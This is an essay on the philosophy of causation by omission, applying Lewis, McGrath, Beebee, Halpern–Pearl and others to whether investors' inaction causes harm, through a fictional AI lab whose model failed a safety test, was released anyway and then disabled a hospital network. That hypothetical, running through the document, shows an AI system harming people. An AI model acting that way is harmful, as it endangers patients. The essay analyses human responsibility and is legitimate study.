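# Causation by omission and which investors' inaction counts as causing AI harm

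## Why every bystander seems to cause the harm

A person causes an event by omission when it happens because they did not do something. In philosophers' usual example, a gardener promises to water a plant while its owner is away but doesn't, and the plant dies. Most people would call the gardener's failure a cause of the death. But the Queen of England did not water the plant either, and if she had, it would have lived. Bernstein's *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions* opens with this pair because both failures count as causes under the simplest test for a cause.

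Investors in artificial intelligence (AI) companies raise the same difficulty. When a company's system does damage, the usual complaint against an investor is that it could have stopped the company and did not, rather than that it built the system. The same may be true of many people with no connection to the company, so anyone who blames the investor for not acting needs a reason for not blaming them too.

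### The dependence test

An omission is someone's not doing a certain kind of act during a stated period, whether or not they ought to have done it. McGrath (2002) uses the word this broadly in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*. In her version of the story, Barry promises to water Alice's plant, and his omission occurs if and only if he doesn't water it during the relevant period. In everyday English, "omission" has a narrower meaning and tends to imply wrongdoing. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* lists several restricted senses, including deliberate failures and broken promises. The broad sense is better here because limiting omissions to people with a duty would exclude the Queen by definition, without explaining why her inaction matters less than the gardener's.

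A harm depends counterfactually on an omission if the harm would not have happened had the person done the omitted act. That act is then a would-be preventer of the harm. The American philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on counterfactual dependence. As *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation* (Baltimore, 2011) explains, one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and a cause is anything connected to the effect by a chain of such dependences. Lewis extended the account from events to absences. A chain can have just one link, so dependence is always enough for causation.

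Applied to the gardener, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The gardener did not water the plant, and the plant died.
2. If the gardener had watered the plant, it would not have died.
3. If a harm would not have happened had someone done an act, their not doing it was a cause of the harm.
4. So the gardener's not watering the plant was a cause of its death.

Put "the Queen" in place of "the gardener" and every line is as true as before.

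On Lewis's account, line 2 is true of the Queen even though she was never going to water the plant. We take the possible situations in which she does water it, pick out those most like the actual world, and check whether the plant lives in them. The plant does live in them, and how unlikely she was to water it makes no difference to the test.

Beebee (2004) considers counting an omission as a cause only if the missing act was a near possibility, but rejects the idea. If a man never looks after his dog, his taking it to a vet may be as remote a possibility as a stranger's doing so. Yet when the dog goes blind from an untreated infection, people still count the owner's inaction as a cause, and not the stranger's. The requirement would also keep the inaction of an investor with a long habit of ignoring its rights from counting as a cause, which seems wrong. Beebee also finds no sensible place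 to draw the line between near and remote possibilities.

The list of causes grows so long because any one person could have saved the plant by watering it. Its death therefore required every possible waterer to fail, so if a million people could have watered it, its death required a million omissions. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, calls this the "Queen of England problem" and observes that each omission is only a joint cause, contributing a very small part of what the death required. By this measure, the gardener's part is no bigger than the Queen's.

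The list of causes also extends beyond people who failed to help. If a woman in Mexico City drinks her coffee, Beebee notes, one cause would be Beebee's own failure to shoot her before she put the kettle on. The absence of a lion from the room would likewise be a cause of someone's reading a page.

### Profligate causation and McGrath's dilemma

If dependence is enough for causation, far too many omissions count as causes. The philosopher Peter Menzies named this problem in 2004. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, report the name as the problem of "profligate causes", while Baltimore reports it as "profligate causation".

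Menzies saw the excess of causes by omission as a worse form of a problem that ordinary causes already have. A smoker who develops lung cancer would not have developed it without lungs, or without having been born, but it is absurd to call his birth a cause of his cancer. People treat such things as background conditions, like the oxygen in the room when someone strikes a match. Lewis was dismissive of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) quotes him calling it "invidious discrimination" and explains his view that there are a great many causes and people pick out the ones that interest them.

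McGrath shows that the problem does not depend on accepting Lewis's theory. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, did not water her plant either. If Barry's omission was a cause and Carlos's was not, something about Barry must make a causal difference. The only candidates seem to be that Barry promised to water the plant and that he was the obvious person to do it. But it is hard to see how a promise could affect what kills a plant, since philosophers commonly take causation to be a natural relation that does not depend on what anyone has promised. On that view, either both omissions are causes or neither is. McGrath states the resulting dilemma: either no omission is ever a cause, or far more omissions are causes than common sense allows.

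Both options have consequences that are hard to accept. If no omission is a cause, then Barry did not cause the plant's death, and a party that could have stopped a disaster by sending a one-line letter caused nothing by not sending it. If all the omissions on the list are causes, then Carlos and a vast number of other people caused the death of a plant they didn't know existed. McGrath proposes instead that causation depends partly on who was supposed to act.

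Lewis accepted the long list of causes, including Carlos's omission. He thought people don't call the omission a cause because the remark, though true, would be irrelevant or misleading. McGrath answers that people deny it was a cause. If someone asked Alice, she would say that Carlos's not watering the plant was not a cause of its death, and she would believe it. Conventions of polite or useful talk can explain why someone doesn't mention a truth, but they do much less to explain why nearly everyone believes the opposite.

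Another response is that the plant died because nobody watered it, not because any particular person didn't. The philosopher Phil Dowe defended a version of this in 2010, using the idea that a cause must have the right level of detail. The gardener's not watering the plant is too specific, because the plant would have lived if the Queen had watered it instead. Nobody's watering it is specific enough. Bernstein objects that this solves the wrong problem, because the gardener's omission and the Queen's are equally detailed, and the puzzle was how to choose between them. Dowe's method counts neither as a cause, and he admits this about the gardener. The method would be little help in judging investors, because the cause of the harm would be that nobody stopped the company, and no particular investor's inaction would count as a cause.

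### A lab, a hospital network and five parties

In a fictional parallel to the plant case, an AI lab releases a new model even though it failed a safety test, and the model then disables a hospital network. Five parties did nothing to stop the release.

| Party | What it holds | An act it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | A veto over releases | Refuse consent to this release |
| Fund B | The right to name one of the lab's seven directors, which it has used | Urge its director to oppose the release |
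| Company C | 15% of the lab in non-voting shares, and a contract to supply its computing | Threaten to withhold the computing |
| Saver D | Ten ordinary shares | Write to the board in protest |
| Billionaire E | Nothing, though E could have bought the lab | Buy the lab and shelve the model |

The period matters for each entry because an omission means not doing something over some stretch of time. For Fund A, that might be the days between the failed test and the release, while for Billionaire E it would have to be long enough to buy a company.

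A veto is one party's legal right to block a decision by refusing consent. It usually comes from a contract or the company's founding documents. It only lets its holder block actions, so Fund A can stop a release but can't use the veto to make the lab run more tests or build something else.

A board seat gives an investor less power. Directors normally decide by majority, so a board of seven needs four votes to carry a decision when everyone votes. Fund B named a director, and that director, not the fund, has one vote, takes part in the discussion and sees papers that outsiders never see.

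An ordinary share also usually carries a vote at the shareholders' meeting, where owners elect directors and approve a few large steps such as a merger. Shareholders do not usually vote on whether to release a product. A non-voting share carries a claim on profits but generally no vote. Company C, which owns 15% of the lab, may therefore have less formal say over who sits on the board than Saver D, who owns ten shares. Any influence C has over the lab comes from the computing contract, and C would have that influence even if it owned no shares.

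Billionaire E is in the same position as the Queen of England in the plant case, a bystander who could have prevented the harm but didn't. *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022) uses Jeff Bezos instead of the Queen, comparing his failure to water the plants with their owner's. If E had bought the lab and shelved the model, the hospital network would have kept running, so E's omission passes the dependence test. So does the omission of everyone else who could have made the same purchase. They pass partly because the table describes the act as "buy the lab and shelve the model", which already includes success. "Write to the board in protest" does not, so Saver D may fail the test.

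We need not find a single culprit among the five. Henne and colleagues point out that the problem of profligate causes does not assume that each effect has one cause. If two friends both promise to water a plant and neither does, both failures can be causes of its death. Similarly, Fund A and Fund B might both be causes of what happened to the hospitals. But dependence alone gives no reason to count them and leave out E.

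### Cause, blame and payment

People resist calling E a cause partly because they hear it as an accusation or the start of a lawsuit. But who caused the harm, who is to blame for it and who must pay for it are separate questions, and the answers can differ.

People cause many things they can't be blamed for because, as Sartorio notes, we bring about countless effects we could not have foreseen. If the lab had hidden the failed test from Fund A, the fund's silence might still have been a cause of the harm, but its ignorance of the test would be a good defense against blame.

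Sartorio also argues for the converse, that someone can be responsible for a harm without having caused it. In her example, a chemical leaks at a plant, and the only way to prevent an explosion is for two workers in separate rooms to press their buttons at the same moment. Both know what to do, but each decides to keep reading a magazine. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other worker would not have pressed the second button. Sartorio concludes that neither worker's omission caused the explosion, but that both workers are responsible for it. Her conclusion about causation is open to dispute, but it would be strange to excuse both workers because each could point to the other's negligence. A board on which several directors all stay silent could be a similar case.

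One can separate cause from blame, counting every bystander as a cause and using blame to distinguish between them. This position is consistent, but it makes the word "cause" uninformative. Telling the hospitals that Fund A's inaction was a cause would tell them nothing about Fund A that was not also true of Billionaire E, so the finding could not help explain why A, rather than E, has something to answer for.

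Whether someone must pay for a harm is a separate question from whether they caused it. An insurer pays for a fire that it did not start and could not have put out. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness even if it chose and supervised that employee well. Shareholders usually have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If the hospitals won a judgment large enough to bankrupt the lab, Saver D would lose the value of ten shares and owe nothing more for the lab's debts, whether or not D's silence was a cause of the harm.

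## Could this party have prevented the harm?

To judge whether an investor's inaction caused a harm, start with what would have happened if the investor had acted. Promises and duties can wait, because they matter little here if acting would have achieved nothing. There are four things to find out:

1. The act. Name one thing the party did not do, and describe it as something the party could have done by itself. "Refuse consent to this release" is such an act. "Stop the release" is not, because it already includes everyone else's reaction.
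2. The time. Find the period in which the party could have acted and still made a difference. If Fund A's contract gives it ten days to refuse consent, those ten days are the period.
3. What the party knew. Check whether it knew about the release and the failed safety test, or could easily have found out.
4. What would have followed. Work out how the lab and everyone else would have responded, and whether the hospital network would still have gone down.

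If nobody told Fund A that a release was coming, it had no real opportunity to refuse consent. If it knew about the release but not the failed test, it could easily have refused, and its ignorance bears on blame instead. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern add in *Responsibility and Blame* that what a party should have known can matter too, as when a doctor overlooks a drug's well-documented side effect.

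### Writing the decision as equations

When only one investor holds a veto, it is easy to work out what would have happened if that investor had used it. This is harder when several parties share the power to block, and structural equations help with those cases. A structural equation sets the value of one variable from the values of others. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, compares it to an assignment in a computer program, because the variables on the right determine the one on the left, but not the reverse.

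Suppose three investors, X, Y and Z, each hold a veto over releases. Give each investor a variable that is 1 if it objects and 0 if it stays silent, and give the release a variable that is 1 if it goes ahead. The rule is:

release = 1 if X + Y + Z = 0; otherwise release = 0

All three stayed silent, so the release went ahead. If we set X to 1, leave Y and Z at 0, and apply the rule again, the release becomes 0, so it depended on X's silence. The same steps show that it also depended on Y's silence and on Z's, so no investor can excuse itself by citing the silence of the other two.

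The model leaves out whatever made the investors keep quiet, along with background facts such as the lab's electricity supply. Only variables in the model can be causes, so two people may disagree about causes because they have drawn different models. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage, since the argument then moves to which model describes the world better. Investors are easier to model than most things because much of the rule is already written in the company's charter or the investor's contract.

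Now suppose that only two investors, X and Y, have a say, and that they must object together to block a release:

release = 0 if X + Y = 2; otherwise release = 1

Both investors stayed silent. If we set X or Y alone to 1, the release still goes ahead, so each investor can truthfully say that its objection alone would have changed nothing. Neither silence passes the dependence test, which lawyers call the but-for test, even though the release went ahead only because both stayed silent. Sartorio's two workers were in the same position, since each needed the other to press a button too.

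This often happens on boards. If four of seven directors must object to block a release and none does, one director alone could not have blocked it, because three more would have had to object.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl address a similar problem in *Causes and Explanations*. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The fire therefore didn't depend on the first match or on the second, but it would be odd to conclude that neither arsonist burned down the forest. Halpern and Pearl's solution is to test for dependence after changing other facts. If the second arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the first arsonist's match, so that match is a cause.

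Put in terms of omissions, their definition has three conditions:

1. The omission and the harm both occurred.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables so that the harm happens if the party stays silent and does not happen if it acts.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together be a cause of the fire.

Halpern and Pearl had to restrict which changes we may imagine. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, even though his rock hit nothing. So the definition also requires that, with the supposed cause in place, the effect still happens when we restore any of the facts between cause and effect to their actual values.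 If we restore the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, while still imagining that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

In the joint veto, if Y had objected, X's silence would have decided whether the release went ahead. X's silence is therefore a cause of the release, and Y's is too, for the same reason. On the board, a director's silence would have been decisive if three others had objected, since a fourth objection would have blocked the release.

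Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party decisive. A party that is not a cause scores 0. In one of their examples, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner would have had a degree of 1.

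| Who can block the release | Who objected | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility for each silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three veto-holders | Nobody | 0 | 1 |
| Two investors acting together | Nobody | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four of seven directors | Nobody | 3 | 1/4 |

A silent director's score goes up when colleagues object. If three directors had objected, each of the four who stayed silent would score 1, because any one of them could have stopped the release. That seems right, but the scores do not show how to divide damages, because they do not add up to 1. The three veto-holders' scores total 3, and the seven directors' scores total 1¾. Chockler and Halpern also warn that their scores do not measure moral responsibility, which would also depend on intentions and on what else a person could have done.

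Halpern admits the formula is naive and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2 to the power k, which would leave the joint veto's score at 1/2 but cut each director's to 1/8. Blocks of votes are a more serious problem, especially for shareholders. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all its votes the same way, only the larger voter is a cause. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter scores 1/2, because a 4–4 split by the larger one would make the three votes decisive. It would still score 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger voter had 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make a vote decisive, which gives the voter with three votes 3/8. The score needs some correction of this kind before it can be used to compare large and small shareholders.

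### Stricter versions of the test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises the definition so that, when we test whether something is a cause, we may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. In the joint veto, the two silences together are then the cause, and each is part of it but not a cause by itself.

In one of his examples, two companies dump pollutant in a river and the fish die. The first dumps 100 kilograms and the second 60. If it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause on every version of the definition. If 50 kilograms was enough, each is a cause on the original version, but on the revised one only the two together are. If it took 80 kilograms, the revised version makes the first company the only cause. On the original version, whether the second company is also a cause depends on whether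 the first could have dumped between 20 and 80 kilograms, which seems to have little to do with what the second company did.

The original definition also gives strange results for dissenters, as Jonathan Livengood pointed out. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory. They become causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, because we can then imagine eight of A's voters moving to that candidate. That would make the count 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could force a tie by joining them. By the same reasoning, a director who voted to postpone a release might be a cause of the release because cancelling it was also on the agenda. The revised definition avoids this result, which is a good reason to prefer it. The choice of definition makes little difference to X and Y, who are on the list either way, as causes or as parts of one.

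Research on group decisions often uses a still stricter test. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) explains that many papers define a party as responsible only if it had a strategy that would have avoided the harm no matter what the others did. Neither X nor Y had such a strategy. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this kind of result a "responsibility gap". In their example, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of pollutant, and the gap covers every outcome in which either factory dumps.

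Having parties decide in sequence can close part of the gap. If the second factory decides after the first and sees that the first has dumped nothing, it can save the fish by itself. According to *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, simultaneous decisions are probably the worst choice for anyone who wants to hold individuals responsible. The last director on a board that votes in turn might know that three colleagues have already objected, which no director would know in a simultaneous ballot.

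The strategy test is too strict for judging investors because it considers what others could have done, when what they would have done matters more. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses the example of the US president, whose veto Congress can override. The test would clear a president who signed a bad bill, since he had no guaranteed way of stopping it. But if Congress lacked the votes for an override, the bill became law only because he signed it. Similarly, a fund should not escape responsibility because other investors could have overridden its veto, if none of them would have.

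### "It would have happened anyway"

An investor can reply that the harm would have happened anyway. It might argue that if it had withdrawn its money, another investor would have replaced the funding; that if it had used its veto, the board would have overridden it; or that if it had stopped the release, a rival lab would have released a similar model a few months later.

Two of McGrath's variants of the plant story help to separate these versions. In one, Bertha hates the plant and would have doused it with acid if Barry had watered it, so it would have died either way. Barry's omission still looks like a cause, because the plant actually died of thirst and watering it was his job. In the other, Alice asks Barry to turn on a sprinkler and he doesn't, but the sprinkler would have broken down before any water reached the plant.

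McGrath finds neither variant decisive. Death by acid may be a different event from death by thirst, in which case the actual death did depend on Barry's omission. In the sprinkler variant, the plant would fairly clearly have died the same death, but it is less clear that Barry's omission caused it. She leaves the question open and limits her account to harms that depend on the omission.

The rival lab is like Bertha, because a veto would have stopped the release that took down the hospitals, and any later damage would have come from a different model with its own faults. The override is like the broken sprinkler, because the same model would still have been released and done the same damage. The replacement investor is also like the broken sprinkler, provided the new money would have arrived in time. The rival-lab defence is therefore the weakest, because a fund that relies on it concedes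 that it could have prevented the actual harm. If a fund can show that the board would have overridden its veto, then the veto would not have prevented the harm.

The defence also depends on how one describes the harm. *Causes and Explanations* discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain caused the fire to come in June rather than May, but it did not cause the forest to burn, since the forest would have burned anyway. Suppose the lab's model disabled the hospital network in March, and a rival's model would have disabled it in September. Fund A's silence caused the network to fail in March, which matters to a patient who missed an operation that month, though it may not have caused the network to fail at some point that year.

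The Halpern–Pearl definition does not settle the override defence, because the answer depends on how we model the case. Suppose one variable records whether the board overrides a veto. Fund A never used its veto, so the board never overrode it. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine the fund using its veto, the veto succeeds, so the fund's silence is a cause. If the variable instead records that the board already had the votes for an override, holding that fixed makes the veto fail. The same difficulty arises in Chockler and Halpern's example of Suzy, whose degree of responsibility is 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if we may not. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) proposes ranking situations by how normal they are to decide which ones we may imagine.

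Evidence will often matter more than the choice of definition. A fund that says another investor would have replaced its money should be able to name that investor and show that it had the cash and would have invested despite the failed test. The fund should also say how long the replacement would have taken, because a lab that needed three months to find new money might have used that time to fix the model. If two funds each name the other as the replacement, their case resembles the joint veto, where each scores 1/2 rather than 0.

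### When acting would only have improved the odds

Often nobody can be sure what would have happened if a party had acted. Structural equations are deterministic, so Halpern handles uncertainty by listing the situations that might be the actual one and giving each a probability. Suppose a fund's veto would have cut the chance of a harm from 0.9 to 0.4. Out of 100 equally likely situations, the harm happens in 90 if the fund stays silent and in 40 if it uses its veto. If the veto never causes a harm that silence would have avoided, it prevents the harm in 50 situations. It makes no difference in the other 50, because the harm happens either way in 40 and never happens in 10.

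Before the release, there is a 50% chance that the fund's silence will be decisive. Once the harm has happened, we can rule out the 10 harmless situations, and the chance rises to 50 in 90, or about 56%. The silence was therefore probably decisive, which is enough for a court that asks what is more likely than not. If the veto had cut the risk only to 0.5, the chance would be 40 in 90, or about 44%, which is not enough. The result depends on whether a veto would have cut the risk to 0.4 or 0.5, which nobody could estimate very precisely.

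Chockler and Halpern define a party's "degree of blame" as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed or should have believed. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A fund that knew the odds of 0.9 and 0.4 before the release would have a degree of blame of 0.5, if its silence doesn't count as a cause in cases where the harm would have happened anyway.

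### The five parties

Suppose that in the case of the lab and the hospital network, none of the seven directors objected, and four objections would have blocked the release. The table describes each act as something the party could have done alone, so Billionaire E's act is now an offer to buy the lab.

| Party | The act | What else would have had to be different | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
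| Fund A | Refuse consent | Nothing | 1 |
| Fund B | Urge its director to oppose the release | Three other directors object | 1/4 |
| Company C | Threaten to withhold computing | Nothing, if the lab had no other supplier | 1 |
| Saver D | Write to the board | The board listens to the letter | 1/2 |
| Billionaire E | Offer to buy the lab | Nothing, if the owners would have sold | 1 |

Fund B's score assumes that its director would have followed the fund's advice. If the director would have ignored that advice, the score falls to 1/5. Company C's score depends on whether the lab would have taken the threat seriously.

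Saver D's score is absurd. The letter would almost certainly have achieved nothing, so the release did not depend on D's silence. But the original Halpern–Pearl definition allows us to imagine a board that listens to small savers. That counts as a single change, so D scores twice as much as Fund B, which had named one of the directors. If we draw the model so that the letter must persuade four directors one at a time, D's score drops to 1/5. The formula counts changes without regard to how far-fetched they are. It is best kept for votes and joint vetoes, where the changes are much alike, with plain dependence used everywhere else.

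That removes D but not E. The owners might have refused a first offer, but they would probably have sold at a high enough price. E then has the same score as Fund A. An engineer who could have deleted the model the night before the release also scores 1, as does a power company that could have cut off the lab's electricity.

Halpern and Pearl describe the same problem using a hypothetical hospital. Billy is ill, and his doctor forgets to treat him. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have treated him. If the model has no variables for them, only his own doctor's omission is a cause of his still being ill the next day. If we add those variables, all 100 omissions are causes. We could avoid counting Billionaire E's inaction as a cause by leaving E out of the model, but we would need a reason to do so. Billy's own doctor differs from the other 99 because the hospital had assigned Billy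 to him, but the equations don't include that assignment.

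## Whether failing to act can be a cause at all

The hospital assigned Billy to one doctor, but many philosophers would rather keep facts about who was supposed to do what out of a theory of causation. They can either count all 100 doctors' omissions as causes of Billy's illness the next day, as Lewis does, or count none of them, as Beebee does.

### Accepting every omission

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, admits that if absences cause anything, there is "far more of it than we would normally want to mention". For example, the absence of nerve gas in the room would be one cause of the reader being alive, though people would not normally mention it. Lewis thinks those who accept absences as causes must explain why people so often refuse to call them causes, and those who reject them must explain why people so often do. He thinks the first is easier to explain, because people often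 leave a truth unsaid when it is irrelevant, already known, or misleading. If the hospitals' lawyer announced that Billionaire E had caused the outage, the statement would be true on Lewis's view, but it would mislead listeners into assuming that E had some special connection with the lab.

Lewis says the same about births and deaths. A scoffer objects that Lewis's theory makes a person's birth a cause of their death, and Lewis agrees that it is. He imagines that a man's death will be a catastrophe for the god Apollo, who orders an underling to make sure it never happens. The underling tries to prevent the man's birth but fails, and the man is born and eventually dies. Apollo could fairly complain that the birth caused the death. Everything on earth went exactly as it would have gone without any gods, so if the birth was a cause in the story, it is also a cause in real life, although there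 it is usually not worth mentioning.

This is also the best argument for Lewis's long list of omissions. If the gods' interest can't make a birth a cause, Barry's promise shouldn't make his failure to water the plant a cause.

McGrath objects that people sincerely deny that Carlos was a cause. Lewis took his list of reasons for silence from the philosopher Paul Grice, and McGrath compares the omissions with one of Grice's own examples. Someone standing a few feet from a red postbox in daylight would sound odd saying "That looks red to me", because the remark suggests some doubt about the color. But nobody in that position would deny that it looks red. McGrath allows that conversation can sometimes lead people to say false things. A professor might tell hungry colleagues that there are no Indian restaurants nearby, when there is one that won't admit philosophers. But the professor knows about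 the restaurant, whereas Alice doesn't privately believe that Carlos killed her plant.

Lewis's defenders could say that Alice hasn't thought it through. Many people would at first deny that Caesar's birth caused his death, and some would change their minds after someone traced the events connecting the two. McGrath replies that a similar explanation doesn't change people's minds about Carlos. They agree that the plant would have lived if he had watered it, but conclude that dependence isn't enough for causation. I expect a hospital director would reach the same conclusion after learning that the network would have stayed up if E had bought the lab.

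Flora used to water her neighbor's orchids, then stopped, and they died. Beebee concedes a little more to Lewis, accepting that some people, if asked directly, might agree that the other neighbors' omissions were causes too. But the orchids would also have lived if the roof had leaked above them in a rainstorm, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. Beebee doubts that many people would call the absence of the cow a cause. She admits that this is a guess, and experiments can check it.

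Lewis's defense is weakest when the question of causes matters most, as when a lawyer asks E directly, "Was your failure to buy this lab a cause of the outage?" Irrelevance is a good reason not to bring E up, but it doesn't apply once the lawyer has asked, and on Lewis's view E would have to answer yes to be truthful.

Part of Lewis's later theory might have shortened the list. The first published version of his essay (2000) replaces simple dependence with "influence". One event influences another if a range of "not-too-distant" changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. Lewis lets context settle which changes are too distant. If a fielder catches a ball in front of a high wall with a window behind it, whether he saved the window depends on how seriously we take the chance of the ball clearing the wall. Someone could dismiss E's purchase of the lab as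 too distant in the same way. Lewis doesn't do so, and Beebee's neglectful dog owner shows the danger, since a fund that had never used its veto might also be excluded as a cause, along with E.

### Accepting none

Beebee denies that omissions are causes mainly because she takes causation to link one event to another. When a gardener doesn't water a plant, no event of not-watering occurs that could be linked to the plant's death. Lewis agrees that absences are nothing at all. When the beer in a fridge runs out, no thing called "an absence of beer" takes its place. But he concludes that causation can occur without one of the two things it normally relates, while Beebee denies that such cases involve causation.

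One way to avoid the choice is to treat the omission as an event, namely whatever the person did instead. Suppose the gardener was painting his fence. Bernstein points out that watering the plant would have taken ten minutes at any time that week, so no particular ten minutes of painting can be the omission. Painting the fence also did nothing to the plant. Similarly, Fund A's partners held meetings, travelled and slept during the ten days in which the fund could have refused consent, but none of those activities disabled a hospital network.

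Like Beebee, Phil Dowe concludes that omissions aren't causes, but he argues from physics. On his theory, a cause is connected to its effect by processes that carry a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. A rock that breaks a window passes momentum to it. A fund that sends no letter has no such connection to a later harm. Dowe calls the link between an omission and a harm "quasi-causation". Roughly, an omission quasi-causes a harm if something else really caused the harm and the missing act would have prevented that. He appeals to a feeling that some of these cases aren't real causation. For example, your failure to poison a plant doesn't seem to cause its survival. Bernstein notes that philosophers disagree about whether this feeling reflects a real difference.

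Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, also denies that omissions are causes. He argues that an omission is simply the absence of an act, and that an absence can't cause anything.

All three must say common sense is wrong about Barry. Beebee replies that Lewis must say it is wrong about Carlos. She thinks any theory without norms will contradict common sense somewhere, because people use norms to tell the two cases apart. If so, ordinary judgments about omissions can't decide between her view and Lewis's.

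### Explaining without causing

Beebee still has to explain why it seems so natural to say that Barry killed the plant. Her answer is that people confuse causing something with explaining it. She borrows Lewis's idea that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which one can do without naming a cause. Compare three statements about President Kennedy:

1. Oswald's shot caused Kennedy's death.
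2. Kennedy died because Oswald shot him.
3. Kennedy died because somebody shot him.

The first names a cause, but the third does not, because there was no event of "somebody or other" shooting Kennedy separate from Oswald's shot. The third still explains Kennedy's death, because we learn from it that the events leading to it included a shooting.

"The orchids died because Flora didn't water them" works in a similar way. It means that Flora's watering them was not part of the history of their death, and that if she had watered them, the roots would have taken up the water and the plants would have lived. So the sentence "the network went down because Fund A didn't refuse consent" could be true in an incident report even if the fund's silence caused nothing.

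McGrath replied to an earlier draft of Beebee's paper that Carlos's omission would then explain the death of Alice's plant just as well as Barry's. If people call an omission a cause whenever it explains something, they should call Carlos's a cause, and they don't. In the published paper, Beebee accepts that omissions like Carlos's are explanations. It is true, she writes, that the orchids died because you didn't water them, but that is a bad explanation to give someone who wants to know whom to blame. Likewise, she attended a seminar because no polar bear attacked her, but it is hard to think of anyone that answer would satisfy.

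Beebee answers McGrath by applying Lewis's defense to "because" instead of "cause", so she faces the objection McGrath made to Lewis. People think it is false, not just unhelpful, to say that the plant died because of Carlos. Beebee says they mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one, and she admits that Lewis could say the same about causes. She claims only that her view is no worse than his, which seems right on this point. Her reply also means that her distinction can't separate Fund A from Billionaire E, since "because E didn't buy the lab" is as true as "because Fund A didn't refuse consent".

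*Absence Causation and a Liberal Theory of Causal Explanation* (2015) builds on Beebee's approach. In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle reject both Beebee's approach and Dowe's in favor of explanations that contrast what happened with some alternative. Stephen Mumford goes further than Beebee and argues that absences can explain things, but not causally.

### Guns, beheadings and holes in the heart

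The strongest case against denying that absences can be causes comes from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who argues that absences are part of the most ordinary examples of causation, such as firing a gun. In many guns, a catch holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the catch away, and its absence lets the spring drive a hammer or pin into the cartridge. The shooter's finger gives the bullet none of its energy and only removes an obstacle. If absences cause nothing, the causal chain from the finger to the bullet is broken, and the shooter didn't cause the victim's death.

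Beheading also kills partly through an absence. The axe cuts off the flow of blood, and the victim dies because oxygen no longer reaches the brain. Schaffer finds the same pattern in every voluntary movement, including the executioner's swing, because a muscle contracts only when calcium moves a protein that was blocking its filaments.

The ban would also have odd results for the hospitals. Suppose a patient was harmed because the disabled network didn't deliver her records to the surgeon. The missing records are an absence, so a strict version of the ban would imply that neither the model, nor the lab that released it, nor anyone else caused her injury, just as it implies that Fund A didn't.

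Medicine also cites absences as causes. Meadows (2024), in *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, gives the example of Fallot's tetralogy, a heart defect in which missing tissue between two chambers leaves the body short of oxygen. No event could replace the missing tissue as the cause, because different blood fills the gap at each moment and, during surgery, the gap may contain only air. Meadows argues that anyone who calls such well-supported claims false needs a strong reason. Citing a theory on which only events are causes begs the question, Meadows adds, because a theory of causation should fit what science has found about causes.

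Dowe and Moore could reply that a shooting victim's death merely depends on the person who pulled the trigger and isn't caused by them. That reply is consistent, but it implies that shootings and beheadings don't cause death, when they are among the clearest examples of things that do. Schaffer's argument is therefore a good reason to reject the ban on counting omissions as causes.

But it doesn't settle which absences count as causes. The victim of the shooting would also have lived if he had been wearing a bulletproof vest. Cardiologists blame the lack of oxygen on the missing heart tissue, but not on the missing Gore-Tex patch that surgeons use to repair the hole, although either would have helped. Meadows thinks philosophers haven't tried to draw this line often enough to conclude that it can't be drawn.

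### Two concepts of causation

Ned Hall suggested in 2004 that both sides are partly right because "cause" covers two relations. One is production, in which a cause brings about its effect through a connected process, as when one domino knocks over the next. The other is counterfactual dependence.

Production and dependence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suzy's throw produced the bottle's shattering, for instance, but the shattering didn't depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In another case, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot down a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The destruction depends on the fighter pilot without being produced by him, since he did nothing to the target and may have been far away.

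Omissions are causes only in the sense that effects depend on them. Bernstein notes a further difference Hall drew, which is that whether one thing produces another is settled by what happens between them, while dependence can disappear because of something elsewhere. For example, the release may not have depended on Fund A's silence if the directors, in a meeting the fund knew nothing about, already had the votes to override a veto.

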